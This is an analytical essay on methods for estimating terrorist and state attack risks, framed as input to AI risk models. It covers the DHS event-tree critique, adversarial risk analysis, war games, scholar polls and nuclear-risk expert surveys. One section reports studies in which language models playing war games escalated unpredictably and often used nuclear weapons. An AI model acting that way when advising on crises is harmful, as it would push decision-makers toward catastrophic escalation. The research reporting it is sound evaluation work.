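The committee's argument holds only if errors at different stages are unrelated. Suppose two successive choices each have a probability of either 10% or 30%, with both values equally likely, and an analyst who underestimates one choice also underestimates the other. The chance of both choices then averages 5%, whereas multiplying their average probabilities of 20% gives 4%. An analyst who misunderstands a group will probably misjudge several of its decisions in the same direction. Battelle's calculation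 left out this effect too, because it drew the probabilities for each branching point independently.

The clearest mathematical error concerned groups that keep attacking until someone stops them. If each further attack succeeds with probability p, the expected number of successful attacks, counting the first, is 1/(1 − p). Battelle had used 1 + p/(1 − p)². At p = 0.9, which the committee chose as an illustration, Battelle's formula gives 91 attacks instead of 10.

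The department admitted the mistake but said that p had averaged between 0.56 and 0.64, so the formula had only roughly doubled the number of attacks. It added that the error was the same for every agent and so could not have changed the ranking. This second claim is doubtful because, in the tree, the chance of repeated attacks depended on the kind of group, and different groups could prefer different targets and therefore different agents. The error could have overstated the risk of an agent favoured by groups that attack repeatedly, relative to other agents, by up to a factor of two.

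Finally, the committee objected to reporting only each agent's share of the total risk. If better alarms and medical care cut deaths from every agent by two-thirds, the shares would not change. The department answered that White House staff had asked for relative risks. Those are enough to decide which vaccine to develop first, but deciding how much to spend on vaccines altogether also requires an estimate of the total risk.

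### The department's reply

In a written response to a draft of the review, DHS (2008) denied that its model ignored attackers' intelligence, arguing that the analysts had discussed terrorists' aims and reasoning before giving their probabilities. By its account, one committee member, Stephen Pollock, had defended this view at a meeting in 2007. The analysts may well have reasoned carefully, but readers can't tell from a single probability which aims they had in mind or how to revise it if the defences change.

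The department's objection to the committee's alternatives was stronger. Those models assumed that attackers would know which attack would cause the most harm and choose it. The department pointed out that even the US government, after years of work, could not always predict the consequences of an attack. A realistic model would use the consequences that attackers expect, and intelligence agencies know even less about those than about what attackers do. A model that assumes well-informed attackers would have fit Aum Shinrikyo's leader poorly, because his lieutenants exaggerated their progress.

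The department also commissioned a poll of seven prominent risk analysts. Barry Ezell, an army analyst, and Detlof von Winterfeldt, a decision scientist at the University of Southern California, asked them about using probabilities and event trees for terrorism. Five agreed that these were useful. The other two, Vicki Bier and Yacov Haimes, had reservations about using them alone but wanted to supplement them with other methods, not replace them.

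This is good evidence that the field had not rejected event trees, but it does not show that the 2006 assessment was sound. The question was about the method in general, and the respondents did not necessarily know the department's model. Ezell and von Winterfeldt's accompanying note in favour of the method cites work by six of the seven. Von Winterfeldt also directed a university centre that was helping the department with the next edition of the assessment.

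The committee also called the model's method for estimating the spread of disease too complex for the available data. The department replied that the committee had examined plans for the 2008 edition by mistake, and that the committee's text closely followed an email from Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist who had heard only part of one presentation. Lipsitch had suggested replacing the model with a day of structured discussion for each agent. Specialists in the disease, in public health and in epidemic modelling would estimate the chances of three outcomes: total infections close to the number caused by the attack itself, many more than that, or an epidemic across much of the population. Experts can probably estimate these chances more reliably than dozens of technical quantities.

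Alongside the event tree, the 2006 team scored the agents on several criteria, and this much simpler exercise confirmed 75% to 80% of the tree's priorities. The department cited this result in its defence, but it also supports the committee's complaint about excess detail. If a government only needs a ranking, most of the tree's thousands of probabilities may add little.

### Later editions and audits

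For the 2008 edition, the department planned a more formal elicitation, modelled on one for nuclear reactors. The experts would include intelligence analysts and terrorism researchers from START. They would meet to share information and receive training, then study for a week or two. After giving individual estimates, they would discuss the combined results and revise their estimates. They would answer some questions in two orders, target first and agent first, because nobody knew whether terrorists chose the target or the agent first.

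These changes dealt with some of the weaknesses in how Battelle had collected the judgments, but the experts still assigned probabilities to attackers' choices. Parnell and colleagues wrote that nothing in the 2008 edition would have changed the committee's conclusion.

The assessments are classified, so outsiders know more about how they were used than about what they contain. Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that the department had spent at least $70 million since 2004 on more than 20 assessments of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. According to GAO's *Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Risk Assessments* (2012), the assessments directly informed only 2 of 12 plans for responding to such attacks and indirectly informed another 7. Planners used them directly in those two because they thought the assessments were more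 accurate than earlier assumptions. Response plans are only one possible use, and under the 2004 directive the assessments were mainly meant to guide research and investment.

GAO had also recommended that the department agree on written procedures with other agencies for developing the assessments. It closed that recommendation after the homeland security and health departments signed a joint plan in late 2012 for one type of assessment.

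### A defence against an attacker who responds

Some of the same people continued the argument in the journal *Risk Analysis*. In 2010, Ezell, von Winterfeldt and three colleagues published *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*. One of those colleagues, Steve Bennett, had managed the assessment for the department. The paper defended event trees as one tool among several, since no single method was likely to be enough. A year later, Gerald Brown, a member of the review committee, and the risk analyst Tony Cox argued against that position.

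In their 2008 note, Ezell and von Winterfeldt had already accepted and answered the most obvious objection, that attack probabilities change when defences do. Equipping airliners against shoulder-fired missiles, for example, would discourage terrorists from using such missiles. They proposed estimating the probabilities under current defences and then again for each new measure.

An invented example shows what happens if nobody does the second step. Without added protection, a successful attack would kill 1,000 people at East station or 600 at West station. Experts estimate from past behaviour that there is a 90% chance the attackers will choose East. The government can afford to reduce deaths by 80% at one station or by 50% at both. If it protects East and the attackers' probabilities stay fixed, the expected deaths are 0.9 × 200 + 0.1 × 600 = 240. But an attacker who sees the defences and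 wants to kill as many people as possible will attack West instead and kill 600.

| Defence | Expected deaths with fixed probabilities | Deaths if the attacker sees the defence |
|---|---|---|
| East only | 240 | 600 |
| West only | 912 | 1,000 |
| Both | 480 | 500 |

Protecting East alone is better if the attack probabilities are fixed, but protecting both is better if the attacker responds to the defences. A government that isn't sure which kind of attacker it faces can ask experts how likely the attackers are to notice the defences and switch targets. With these numbers, protecting both is better only if that probability is above about 71%. Someone who has studied how a group scouts its targets may be able to say whether the probability is above or below 71%, even if they can't estimate it precisely.

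Ezell and von Winterfeldt's approach would also give the right answer here. An expert asked where the attackers would go if the government protected East would say West. But the approach needs a new expert judgment for every possible defence. That is manageable with three options, whereas the eight types of target in the 2006 tree could be protected or left alone in 256 combinations. For a problem of that size, it is easier to model how attackers choose.

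### What the attacker knows

Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, object that an attacker can investigate the options before choosing and may then act on knowledge that the defender lacks. This objection applies even if the attacker never sees the defences.

In their example, plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B has 60%. A successful attack kills a million people. The defender can reduce the deaths to 100,000 for one plan or to 200,000 for both. Without further information, the attacker picks B, so the defender should concentrate on B. But if the attacker can first find out whether B would work, there is a 40% chance that the attacker learns it would not and switches to A. Brown and Cox calculate that protecting against both plans would then save 576,000 lives, compared with 540,000 for protecting against B alone. The table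 converts this into expected deaths and applies their assumptions to two other cases.

| What the attacker can find out first | Expected deaths, protecting against B only | Expected deaths, protecting against both |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B would work | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each plan would work | 342,000 | 144,000 |

Brown and Cox argue that a defender who doesn't know what the attacker can find out should choose the defence with the least bad worst case. That means protecting against both plans, which keeps expected deaths to at most 144,000. But if the attacker turns out to know no more than the defender, this caution results in twice as many deaths.

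An analyst who uses probabilities could reach the same decision by treating the three rows as equally likely, which gives average expected deaths of 194,000 for protecting against B alone and 136,000 for protecting against both. The example is therefore a good argument against assuming that attackers know only what the defender knows, but not against giving their choices probabilities.

Brown and Cox also write that the defender's risk is lowest when the attacker can investigate both plans, because some attacks then never take place. The chance of an attack falls from 100% to 72%, but every remaining attack succeeds, so expected deaths without any defence would rise from 600,000 to 720,000.

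Another of their examples shows how incident records can mislead when they combine attackers of different skill. In the invented data, attacks of type A succeed 46% of the time and those of type B only 11%, so a defender who looked only at these overall rates would want to protect against A.

| Attackers | Success rate, type A | Success rate, type B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 50% | 91% |
| Ordinary | 5% | 10% |
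| All | 46% | 11% |

Type B works better for both groups. It looks worse overall only because elite attackers nearly always chose A. If a new defence against A pushed them towards B, more attacks would succeed. The same problem exists in real databases of attacks, which seldom record how skilled the perpetrators were. This is a reason to consult terrorism researchers who know which members of a group carried out which attacks, though Brown and Cox do not draw that conclusion.

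They also warn that an estimate can become wrong because attackers read it. For example, if attackers see a ranking of five possible attacks and avoid the top two because they expect defences there, the ranking will no longer be correct. This danger is smaller for classified assessments because they are secret, and more serious for public models of AI-enabled attacks, as al-Qaeda's response to Western warnings suggests.

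Ezell and a colleague objected in a letter that intelligence analysts obviously consider what terrorists know. Brown and Cox (2011) replied in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* that analysts cannot take account of knowledge they do not have. This is true, but forecasters often have to predict the actions of people who know more than they do. Missing information should make their probabilities less extreme, and those probabilities can still be well calibrated.

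Brown and Cox's empirical argument is weaker. They cite Tetlock's research as showing that expert probabilities for political events are slightly less useful than random guesses. But Tetlock's experts beat undergraduates, and the Canadian intelligence analysts did far better than chance. Neither group was forecasting secret plots, so Brown and Cox can fairly say only that nobody has shown experts to be good at forecasting them.

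The National Academies' 2023 committee on nuclear risk was closer to Ezell's position. It wanted experts to estimate terrorists' intent, whereas the 2008 committee had wanted analysts to calculate it. The 2023 committee also doubted whether lone attackers behave consistently. That doubt applies most to the 2006 tree's probabilities for individuals and small groups, which are also the attackers that many AI risk models focus on most.

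### Asking about aims and preferences

The 2008 committee proposed three models in which the analyst specifies what attackers want and the model calculates what they would do. In the simplest, the attacker picks the agent and target that would cause the most harm. In the second, the defender moves first, the attacker sees the defences and responds, and the defender then deals with the consequences. The third uses game theory and treats the harm from each combination of moves as uncertain.

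The committee also recommended deleting the stage on how often groups attack. Its models therefore start with someone who has decided to attack. They can help a government decide where to put its defences, but they do not supply an attempt rate, which an AI risk model needs to estimate yearly harm.

In *Identifying and Structuring the Objectives of Terrorists* (2010), Gregory Keeney and von Winterfeldt used statements by al-Qaeda's leaders to work out what the organisation wanted and which of its goals were only means to other goals. This kind of work requires an expert who knows a group's writings and internal disputes, but who doesn't need to be good with probabilities.

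Terrorist leaders' statements are partly propaganda, and their objectives change. An account of Aum Shinrikyo's aims written in early 1989 would have been out of date by mid-1990. In *The Critical Contribution of Risk Analysis to Risk Management and Reduction*, another chapter of the National Academies' 2008 review, the committee cautions experts against interpreting terrorists' values in terms of their own. An analyst who finds mass murder pointless may underrate it as a goal.

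Vicki Bier, one of the seven analysts in the department's poll, wrote *Expert Elicitation of Adversary Preferences Using Ordinal Judgments* (2013) with Chen Wang. In their method, experts only rank targets or attacks by how attractive they would be to an adversary. The analyst then infers from the ranking how much weight the adversary puts on each feature.

Suppose three targets have these invented scores out of ten:

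| Target | Deaths | Symbolic value |
|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 2 |
| Y | 6 | 8 |
| Z | 2 | 9 |

An expert thinks the group would prefer Y, then X, then Z. If w is the weight on deaths and 1 − w is the weight on symbolism, Y beats X only if w is below 0.60, and X beats Z only if w is above 0.47. The ranking therefore puts w between 0.47 and 0.60. If a new defence halves Y's score for deaths, X becomes the favourite for every weight in that range, so the ranking implies that the group would switch to X, even though the expert wasn't asked about that defence.

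Wang and Bier keep the full range of weights that disagreeing experts produce instead of forcing a consensus. The method depends on the analyst listing the right features. If the group actually chooses a target because a member works there, the weights will be meaningless.

In *Adversarial Risk Analysis* (2009), David Ríos Insua, Jesús Ríos and David Banks model the attacker's choice while allowing for uncertainty about the attacker. Banks had served on the 2008 review committee. The analyst describes many possible attackers with different aims, resources and beliefs, calculates what each would do, and uses the share who choose an option as that option's probability.

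In the two-station example, experts might think attackers are as likely as not to notice the protection at East. Of 1,000 simulated attackers, the 500 who notice go to West, and so do 50 of the others, which gives West a probability of 55%. This meets the committee's demand that probabilities come out of the analysis, and it allows for badly informed attackers. But experts have to judge what attackers believe, perhaps including what they believe about the defender's plans, and each extra layer of that reasoning has less evidence behind it.

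Another approach is to have people act out the conflict. In *Role Thinking* (2011), Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong compared this with asking people to think about how each side would see the situation, using nine real conflicts with a choice of possible outcomes. Naval postgraduate students who only thought about the two sides picked the actual decision 31% of the time, and less experienced students 33%. Guessing would have been right 28% of the time. When groups of students played the two sides and dealt with each other, their decisions matched the real ones 60% of the time.

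This suggests that telling a panel to think like a terrorist may achieve very little. The 2008 committee had suggested having small teams play the attackers, and the department replied that its expert working groups offered a similar opportunity. Green and Armstrong's results give some reason to doubt the department's reply. However, role-playing probably works best when known parties negotiate or react to one another. A person planning an attack alone has nobody to interact with, and volunteers playing attackers cannot show how many real people would want to become attackers.

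### Individuals and governments in one chain

The 2006 tree kept its four kinds of attacker separate, but a modeller also needs to know which kind contributes most to the risk. Anders Sandberg and Cassidy Nelson, then at Oxford University, examined this in *Who Should We Fear More* (2020). In their model, an actor must complete a chain of steps to cause a biological event. Powerful actors are more likely to complete each step, but there are far more weak ones.

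In an invented version of their model, 10,000 individuals each have a 10% chance of succeeding at each step, and 10 governments each have a 90% chance. If all of them try, the expected number of successes depends heavily on the number of steps.

| Steps | Successes by individuals | Successes by governments |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 9 |
| 3 | 10 | 7.3 |
| 4 | 1 | 6.6 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 5.9 |

Sandberg and Nelson likewise found that a powerful actor is the more likely culprit when an attack takes many steps, and a weaker one when it takes few. When the steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one matters most. These findings are a reason to question the surveys in which most experts expected terrorists, not states, to carry out a nuclear or biological attack. But AI could make weaker actors the more likely culprits even when there are many steps. If it raised the individuals' chance at each step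 from 10% to 30%, their expected successes on the five-step chain would rise from 0.1 to 24, about four times the governments' total.

The table assumes that everyone attempts an attack, which is least plausible for governments, since they have more to lose and other weapons to use. If each government were a hundredth as likely to try as each individual, individuals would stay ahead of governments on chains of up to five steps instead of three. A modeller choosing between a hundredth and, say, a tenth needs people who study what leaders do when they have a weapon and expect retaliation.

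## How states would react, from history, war games and expert polls

A risk model that includes governments needs separate estimates of whether a state would carry out or sponsor an AI-enabled attack, whether the victim's government would work out who did it and say so, and whether that government would then retaliate or escalate. These estimates depend on one another. In an invented example, a leader considering an attack thinks there is a 60% chance that the victim will identify the attacker and a 25% chance that it will then respond with force, which makes the risk of armed retaliation 15%. If the true figures are 90% and 50%, the risk is 45%, but the leader will decide whether to attack based on the 15% estimate.

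### How officials read an adversary's intentions

*In the Eye of the Beholder* (Yarhi-Milo, 2013) examines how British officials judged Nazi Germany in the 1930s and how American officials judged the Soviet Union under Presidents Carter and Reagan. It draws on more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports, and on interviews with former officials. Political leaders relied heavily on their personal impressions of the other side's leaders, including tone of voice and mood in private meetings, while intelligence services relied mostly on counts of weapons. Reagan's talks with Mikhail Gorbachev did much to change his view of Soviet aims, but American intelligence agencies in the same years still inferred those aims largely from Soviet nuclear forces.

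Judging a state's intent from its military readiness can mislead, and so can trusting what its leader says in private. In April 1938 the British chiefs of staff estimated that German forces would not be ready for war before January 1942, and they assumed that Germany would not risk war until then. Meanwhile the prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, was relying on what Hitler told him in private. Britain was at war with Germany by September 1939.

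Yarhi-Milo's findings are a reason not to fill a panel with only diplomats or only intelligence analysts, because its members would probably all look at the same kind of evidence. She did not test which group judged intentions better, since that would have required establishing what the German and Soviet leaders really wanted, so her findings don't favour either group.

The political scientist Sebastian Rosato goes further, arguing in *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers* (winter 2014–15) that governments can hardly ever be confident of each other's intentions, because those intentions are held by a few people who have reasons to hide them and may change their minds or lose office. Four scholars replied in *Can Great Powers Discern Intentions?* (Glaser, Kydd and colleagues, 2015). Two of them, Charles Glaser and Andrew Kydd, had argued in earlier books that the sacrifices a government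 makes reveal something about its aims. For example, a state planning a war would be less willing than a peaceful one to cut its forces.

A risk model can use uncertain estimates of intent, so it does not need the confidence that Rosato thinks is impossible. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance that a state is hostile at 20%, and thinks a peaceful state is three times as likely as a hostile one to make a certain cut in its forces. If the state makes the cut, the forecaster's estimate should fall to about 8%. It is hard to get people to agree on that three-to-one ratio. Yarhi-Milo found that officials who saw the same costly action often disagreed about what it meant, and Reagan's defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, never accepted Gorbachev's concessions as a sign of peaceful aims. Asking experts for the ratio as well as the final probability would show whether they disagree about the state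 or about what the evidence means.

### Responses to major cyberattacks

Cyberattacks have a longer record of attribution and retaliation than any other kind of attack that AI might assist. The table lists five well-known cases.

| Attack | Blamed on | Time until formal public attribution | Main response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sony Pictures, 2014 | North Korea | Under 4 weeks | American sanctions |
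| WannaCry ransomware, 2017 | North Korea | 7 months | American criminal charges and sanctions |
| NotPetya, 2017 | Russia | Under 8 months | American sanctions, later criminal charges |
| SolarWinds, 2020 | Russia | 4 months after discovery | American sanctions, expulsion of ten diplomats |
| Albanian government systems, 2022 | Iran | Under 8 weeks | Albania broke off diplomatic relations |

None of the victims is known to have responded with armed force, although NotPetya did billions of dollars' worth of damage. But with only five cases, there would be a 5% chance of finding no armed response even if governments used force after 45% of such attacks. These attacks are also famous partly because a government named the culprit, so they cannot show how often attribution fails.

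None of these attacks killed large numbers of people, which is a bigger problem for anyone modelling mass-casualty attacks. An article on the security website War on the Rocks accepts the usual explanations of why cyber conflict has not yet turned into conventional war, but some of those explanations assume that cyber weapons have limited effects. If AI made those effects much worse, past responses would be a poor guide to how governments would respond.

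According to another War on the Rocks article, it is difficult to identify an attacker quickly and confidently enough to support retaliation. Attribution could take even longer for a biological attack, since the Soviet outbreak at Sverdlovsk went 13 years without an official admission.

### What the public would support

The political scientists Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider tested whether people react differently to cyberattacks than to other attacks that cause the same harm. They asked Americans about an attack on a US power plant. The scenario had nine versions, which are listed in Schneider's slides, published by the research company NSI (2018). The attackers used a cyberattack, conventional weapons or a nuclear weapon, and the result was economic damage, loss of life or nuclear fallout. Respondents were less willing to retaliate for a cyberattack than for a physical attack with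 the same consequences. According to a summary on the political science site Good Authority, this held even when the cyberattack killed thousands.

The reason is uncertain. *Responding to Uncertainty* notes that people react to cyberterrorism and conventional terrorism in psychologically similar ways, so a weaker emotional response does not obviously explain the gap. The type of retaliation being considered may partly explain it. Schneider's slides report support for air strikes, whereas Leal and Musgrave (2023), in *Hitting back or holding back in cyberspace*, found that Americans favour answering a cyberattack in kind and will support escalation as the harm grows. People could therefore support a retaliatory cyberattack but oppose air strikes.

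The Monkey Cage's *Frankly, the United States is under attack* (2018) describes a separate survey of 800 people, in which 52% chose to de-escalate a crisis, 30% chose minor diplomatic or economic escalation, and 18% preferred more escalatory options. In a related game, people playing the Chinese leadership tended to wait, gather intelligence and lobby other governments. The Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises?* warns against concluding that cyber operations calm a crisis, since no government has direct experience of using them that way and the attempt could backfire.

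Opinion surveys measure what voters would tolerate, which is only one influence on a government. They are more useful for comparing situations than for setting a probability. If support for air strikes is a third lower after a cyberattack than after a bombing, a modeller has some reason to give air strikes a lower probability after a cyberattack, but not necessarily a third lower.

### War games on cyber and nuclear crises

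In a war game, people play officials in an invented crisis and decide what to do. Organisers usually run a game once or twice, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the scenario from that of the players' personalities. For *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer ran the same game with 115 teams and 580 players in several countries.

Each team of four to six acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state. In the milder crisis, an equally strong rival stirs up an uprising in a disputed region and claims it. In the more severe one, the rival invades and mobilises its nuclear forces. The organisers randomly chose which teams learned that they could hack the rival's nuclear command system and probably prevent a nuclear launch (an "exploit"), and which learned that the rival could do the same to them (a "vulnerability").

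| Condition | Put nuclear forces on alert, milder crisis | Used nuclear weapons, severe crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 11% |
| Exploit only | 41% | 21% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% |

In the game, players mostly said that a vulnerability made them more cautious. Many scholars had expected it to be the main danger, because a government that fears losing control of its weapons might use them first. Teams with an exploit took more risks, apparently because they trusted it too much. But vulnerability also raised the danger of an accidental war, because some teams responded by giving junior commanders the authority to launch or by automating the launch.

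No team used nuclear weapons in the milder crisis, and 9% did in the severe one, which is probably about ten teams. That is enough to compare teams that had an exploit with teams that didn't. If half the teams had the exploit and it made no difference, the chance that nine or more teams that used nuclear weapons would all come from that half would be less than 1 in 500. But ten teams are too few to compare 21% with 11%, a gap of perhaps three teams.

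Schneider and colleagues deliberately made the hacking tool in their game stronger than real ones are likely to be, and say it would be plausible only against a highly centralised command system with few backups. In a later article, *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* (2026), Schneider argues that a network's layout largely determines whether such attacks are feasible. A modeller applying the game's results to a real country therefore also needs someone who knows how that country's command system works.

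### Whether players can stand in for leaders

The players were more experienced than typical survey respondents. About 56% described themselves as senior professionals with at least fifteen years' experience, and 27% had worked in government. But only 16% claimed nuclear expertise, 71% were American, and none was a head of state facing a real war.

Other research gives some reason to trust the differences between conditions. The political scientist Joshua Kertzer compared more than 150 experimental effects from studies of both political elites and ordinary citizens, and found that the two groups usually responded similarly. If leaders are more cautious than players overall but an exploit shifts both groups' choices in the same direction, the game will get the level of risk wrong but correctly show whether the exploit raises or lowers it.

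The levels themselves are much less reliable. A player risks nothing by launching a missile, and may want to see what happens. The game lasted about three hours and had no live opponent, so it could not show how one side's move changes the other's. The players had also never met the rival's leader, and Yarhi-Milo found that such meetings strongly influence real leaders. The National Academies committee notes that war games do not directly give probabilities for scenarios or outcomes. Using the 9% in a risk model as the chance of nuclear use after an invasion would be a mistake.

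### Language models as players

War games with human players are slow and expensive, so researchers have tried using language models as players. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five models run eight invented countries over two simulated weeks. Every model escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and a few runs ended in the use of nuclear weapons. The study had no human players for comparison.

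Max Lamparth and colleagues made that comparison in *Human vs. Machine* (2024), using a fictional crisis between the United States and China played by teams of national security experts, 214 people in all, and by simulated teams. The two groups broadly agreed on strategy but differed on particular actions, and the simulated teams could be more aggressive. Their discussions were also implausibly harmonious. Describing the simulated players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change the results. This is a serious defect in a tool for studying governments, since one of the main things a modeller wants to know is how much depends on who is in charge.

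Benjamin Jensen and colleagues (2025) put seven language models through 400 foreign-policy scenarios and found some markedly more inclined to escalate than others. Kenneth Payne of King's College London (2026) had three newer models play 21 nuclear crises against each other, and at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in about 95% of the games. In the game by Schneider and colleagues, human teams used one in 9% of severe crises. The scenarios and rules were too different for a direct comparison, but a gap that wide is a reason not to substitute simulated leaders for human judgment.

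Simulated players can still help prepare a human game, for instance by revealing ambiguous instructions. Their behaviour would also matter in its own right if officials began to follow AI advice in a crisis. The relevant evidence would then be tests of the specific system a government uses, and the 2024 results would soon be out of date.

### What scholars expected of Russia

Polls of international relations scholars offer a rare chance to check forecasts of what a government will do. The Teaching, Research and International Policy (TRIP) project at the College of William & Mary regularly surveys scholars at American universities. Between 24 and 27 February 2014, it asked whether Russian forces would intervene in Ukraine's political crisis. Good Authority's *Who predicted Russia's military intervention?* reports that only 14% of 905 scholars said yes. By 28 February, Russian forces controlled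 the airport at Sevastopol, in Crimea.

Scholars of Russia or of international security did slightly better than the rest. Those at the 25 top-ranked institutions did worst, as did self-described liberals, which in this field means people who stress the influence of international law and institutions. The site's analyst warned against reading much into one event, since a group of conspiracy theorists who predict an invasion in every crisis would have looked like the best forecasters.

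The project asked about Russia again between 16 December 2021 and 31 January 2022, as Russian troops gathered near Ukraine (Hendrix, Macdonald and colleagues, 2022, *TRIP Snap Poll 16 Report*). The organisers wrote to 4,798 scholars, and 760 replied. About half of those answered questions on Russia and the rest on China.

| In the next year, will... | Yes | No | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia use force against Ukraine's military or in new parts of Ukraine? | 56% | 20% | 24% |
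| China use force against Taiwan? | 11% | 69% | 21% |

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. China held large exercises around Taiwan that August but did not attack it. Of the scholars who gave a definite answer, 74% were right about Russia and 87% about Taiwan. Someone who always predicts that nothing will change would have been right about Taiwan and wrong about Russia. The scholars as a group did better than that, but nobody answered both questions, so the poll can't show which of them could tell the two situations apart.

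The 56% also overstates how many scholars foresaw what happened, because a small raid would have counted as a "yes". *Data on IR scholars and their views on Russia/Ukraine*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, makes this point and gives separate figures for specialists on the region. Of the 60 specialists, 60% said yes and 20% said no. With so few respondents, their four-point lead over the whole sample is meaningless. The post compares them unfavourably with two *Washington Post* reporters, who on 3 December had reported American intelligence about a planned offensive with 175,000 troops.

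A better question at the time was the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will Russia invade Ukraine by December 31, 2022?* (2021), where a "yes" required at least 50,000 Russian troops to enter Ukraine. Its 174 forecasters gave a final probability of 89%, but the question stayed open until 28 February, so that figure may include forecasts made after the invasion was in the news.

### Why so many analysts ruled out an invasion

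Driedger and Polianskii (2023), in *Utility-based predictions of military escalation*, reviewed what prominent experts wrote in the months before Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Most considered a full-scale attack unlikely, usually on the grounds that it would bring Russia heavy casualties, sanctions and isolation, that it could endanger the regime, and that President Putin had ample information to see this.

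The experts were right about how much the invasion would harm Russia, but they underestimated how much risk the Russian leadership would accept and how badly it had misjudged the situation. Russia left a large part of its foreign reserves where Western governments could freeze them, and its foreign minister later said that nobody could have predicted such sanctions. Officials who have since defected say subordinates told the leadership what it wanted to hear.

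Some intelligence services made the same mistake as the scholars. General Thierry Burkhard, then head of the French armed forces, told *Le Monde* in March 2022 that the Americans had been right that Russia would attack, while French services had thought the cost of conquering Ukraine would be monstrous and that Russia had other options. The American agencies, which had misread Iraq in 2002, apparently had better information about Russian plans. But they overestimated the Russian army, so having good information about the decision to attack did not make them good judges of how the attack would go.

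Driedger and Polianskii, who had relied on cost–benefit reasoning themselves, do not conclude that it is useless. The error was to use the analyst's estimate of the costs instead of the leader's. People running an elicitation can separate the two estimates by asking experts what an attack would cost a state, what its leaders think it would cost, and how much risk those leaders would accept. Specialists on a country's leadership are best placed to answer the last two questions, although before 2022 those who knew Russia well had only weak evidence about either.

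The TRIP poll also shows how easily a question about governments can measure preferences instead of the forecasts a risk model needs. It asked what the United States should do if Russia attacked, and 90% of respondents favoured sanctions while only 2% favoured direct operations against Russian forces. For an attack on Taiwan, 8% favoured direct operations. These answers may resemble what an American government would do, but somebody who opposes a war may still expect one.

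### The 2024 panel on nuclear risk

*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* reports the largest survey of specialists on nuclear war. Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked the specialists to estimate the chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period by 2045.

The Forecasting Research Institute and the Open Nuclear Network chose respondents more carefully than Lugar had. They required at least five years' relevant experience, or two years and a graduate degree, and asked prospective participants to nominate two people who would agree with them and two who would disagree. The first survey was completed by 110 experts and 41 superforecasters. The experts' most common field of graduate study was international relations.

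| Group | Median | Middle half of answers | Median as a yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 5% | 1% to 18.5% | 0.24% |
| Superforecasters | 1% | 0.15% to 2.3% | 0.05% |
| American public | 10% | 1% to 35% | 0.50% |

The experts' and superforecasters' estimates differ by a factor of five, but the middle half of the experts' answers spans a factor of more than 18. The choice of experts could therefore matter more than the choice between experts and superforecasters.

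The superforecasters' figure is almost the same as the 0.05% yearly risk that superforecasters in the 2022 existential risk tournament gave for nuclear weapons killing more than a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people. This looks odd, because a catastrophe that kills at least 10 million must be at least as likely, and is probably much more likely. The two groups contained different people and their forecasts covered different periods, so no individual was necessarily inconsistent. The similarity may still be a sign that generalists adjust their estimates of very rare wars too little for the size of the war.

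Williams and colleagues also asked about events before 2030 and how each would change the respondent's forecast of a catastrophe. The last two columns of the table show the median change as a multiple.

| Event before 2030 | Probability, experts | Probability, superforecasters | Change in risk, experts | Change in risk, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fighting between Russia and the US kills over 500 in a year | 5% | 1.8% | ×3.1 | ×2.8 |
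| China invades Taiwan | 25% | 19% | ×2.3 | ×1.9 |
| Fighting between India and Pakistan kills over 500 in a year | 20% | 6.5% | ×1.4 | ×1.0 |
| Iran acquires nuclear weapons | 25% | 30% | ×1.5 | ×1.2 |
| Another new state acquires them | 1% | 5% | ×1.3 | ×1.2 |

The groups agree much more closely on how much an event such as a war over Taiwan would multiply the risk than on how high the overall risk is now. A modeller can therefore worry less about whom to ask for the first estimate than for the second. The superforecasters thought further nuclear proliferation more likely than the other group did, so they were not always the more optimistic group.

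These multiples show how much respondents said their forecasts would change if they learned that an event was going to happen. Part of that change could reflect what the event would reveal about relations between the countries, so the multiples do not measure what the event would cause. In the second survey, on policies, the organisers asked for the causal effect alone. Risk modellers need that kind of answer to compare the world with and without some measure.

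Even conscientious respondents made logical errors. The median participant spent nine hours on the two surveys, but 50 of 151 gave at least one forecast that the organisers had to discard, usually because it contradicted another. It is contradictory, for example, to expect the risk to rise both if an event happens and if it doesn't. Software could catch such contradictions while the expert is still answering.

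### Estimating escalation step by step

Experts still disagree when a war is split into steps. For *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks*, Kwong, Bartoux and Acton (2025) held three workshops in 2024 on crises between the United States and North Korea, Russia and China. The 36 participants included nuclear specialists, country specialists and skilled forecasters. Each received four invented crises in which 25 people had died, and estimated the chance of escalation through five thresholds: 100 more deaths, a nuclear alert by the adversary, nuclear use by the adversary in the region, American nuclear use, and a nuclear strike on an American state.

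For one Chinese scenario, estimates of the chance of reaching the top differed by twenty orders of magnitude. Much of this gap comes from multiplying the probabilities of successive steps. Giving each of five steps a 10% chance produces an estimate of 1 in 100,000, while giving each a 1% chance produces 1 in 10 billion. Kempkey and colleagues' proposed chain from smaller wars to great-power war has three steps that depend on how states respond, so a tenfold disagreement at each would change the result a thousandfold.

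Participants said that escalation was highly uncertain, but on average they attributed 70% to 75% of the risk of a strike on an American state to a single route through the thresholds. For each crisis, the group named between five and eight different routes as the most likely, so most participants must have been too sure of theirs. Kwong and colleagues found no link between participants' fields and their estimates, but the answers varied so much that only a very large difference would have been detectable.

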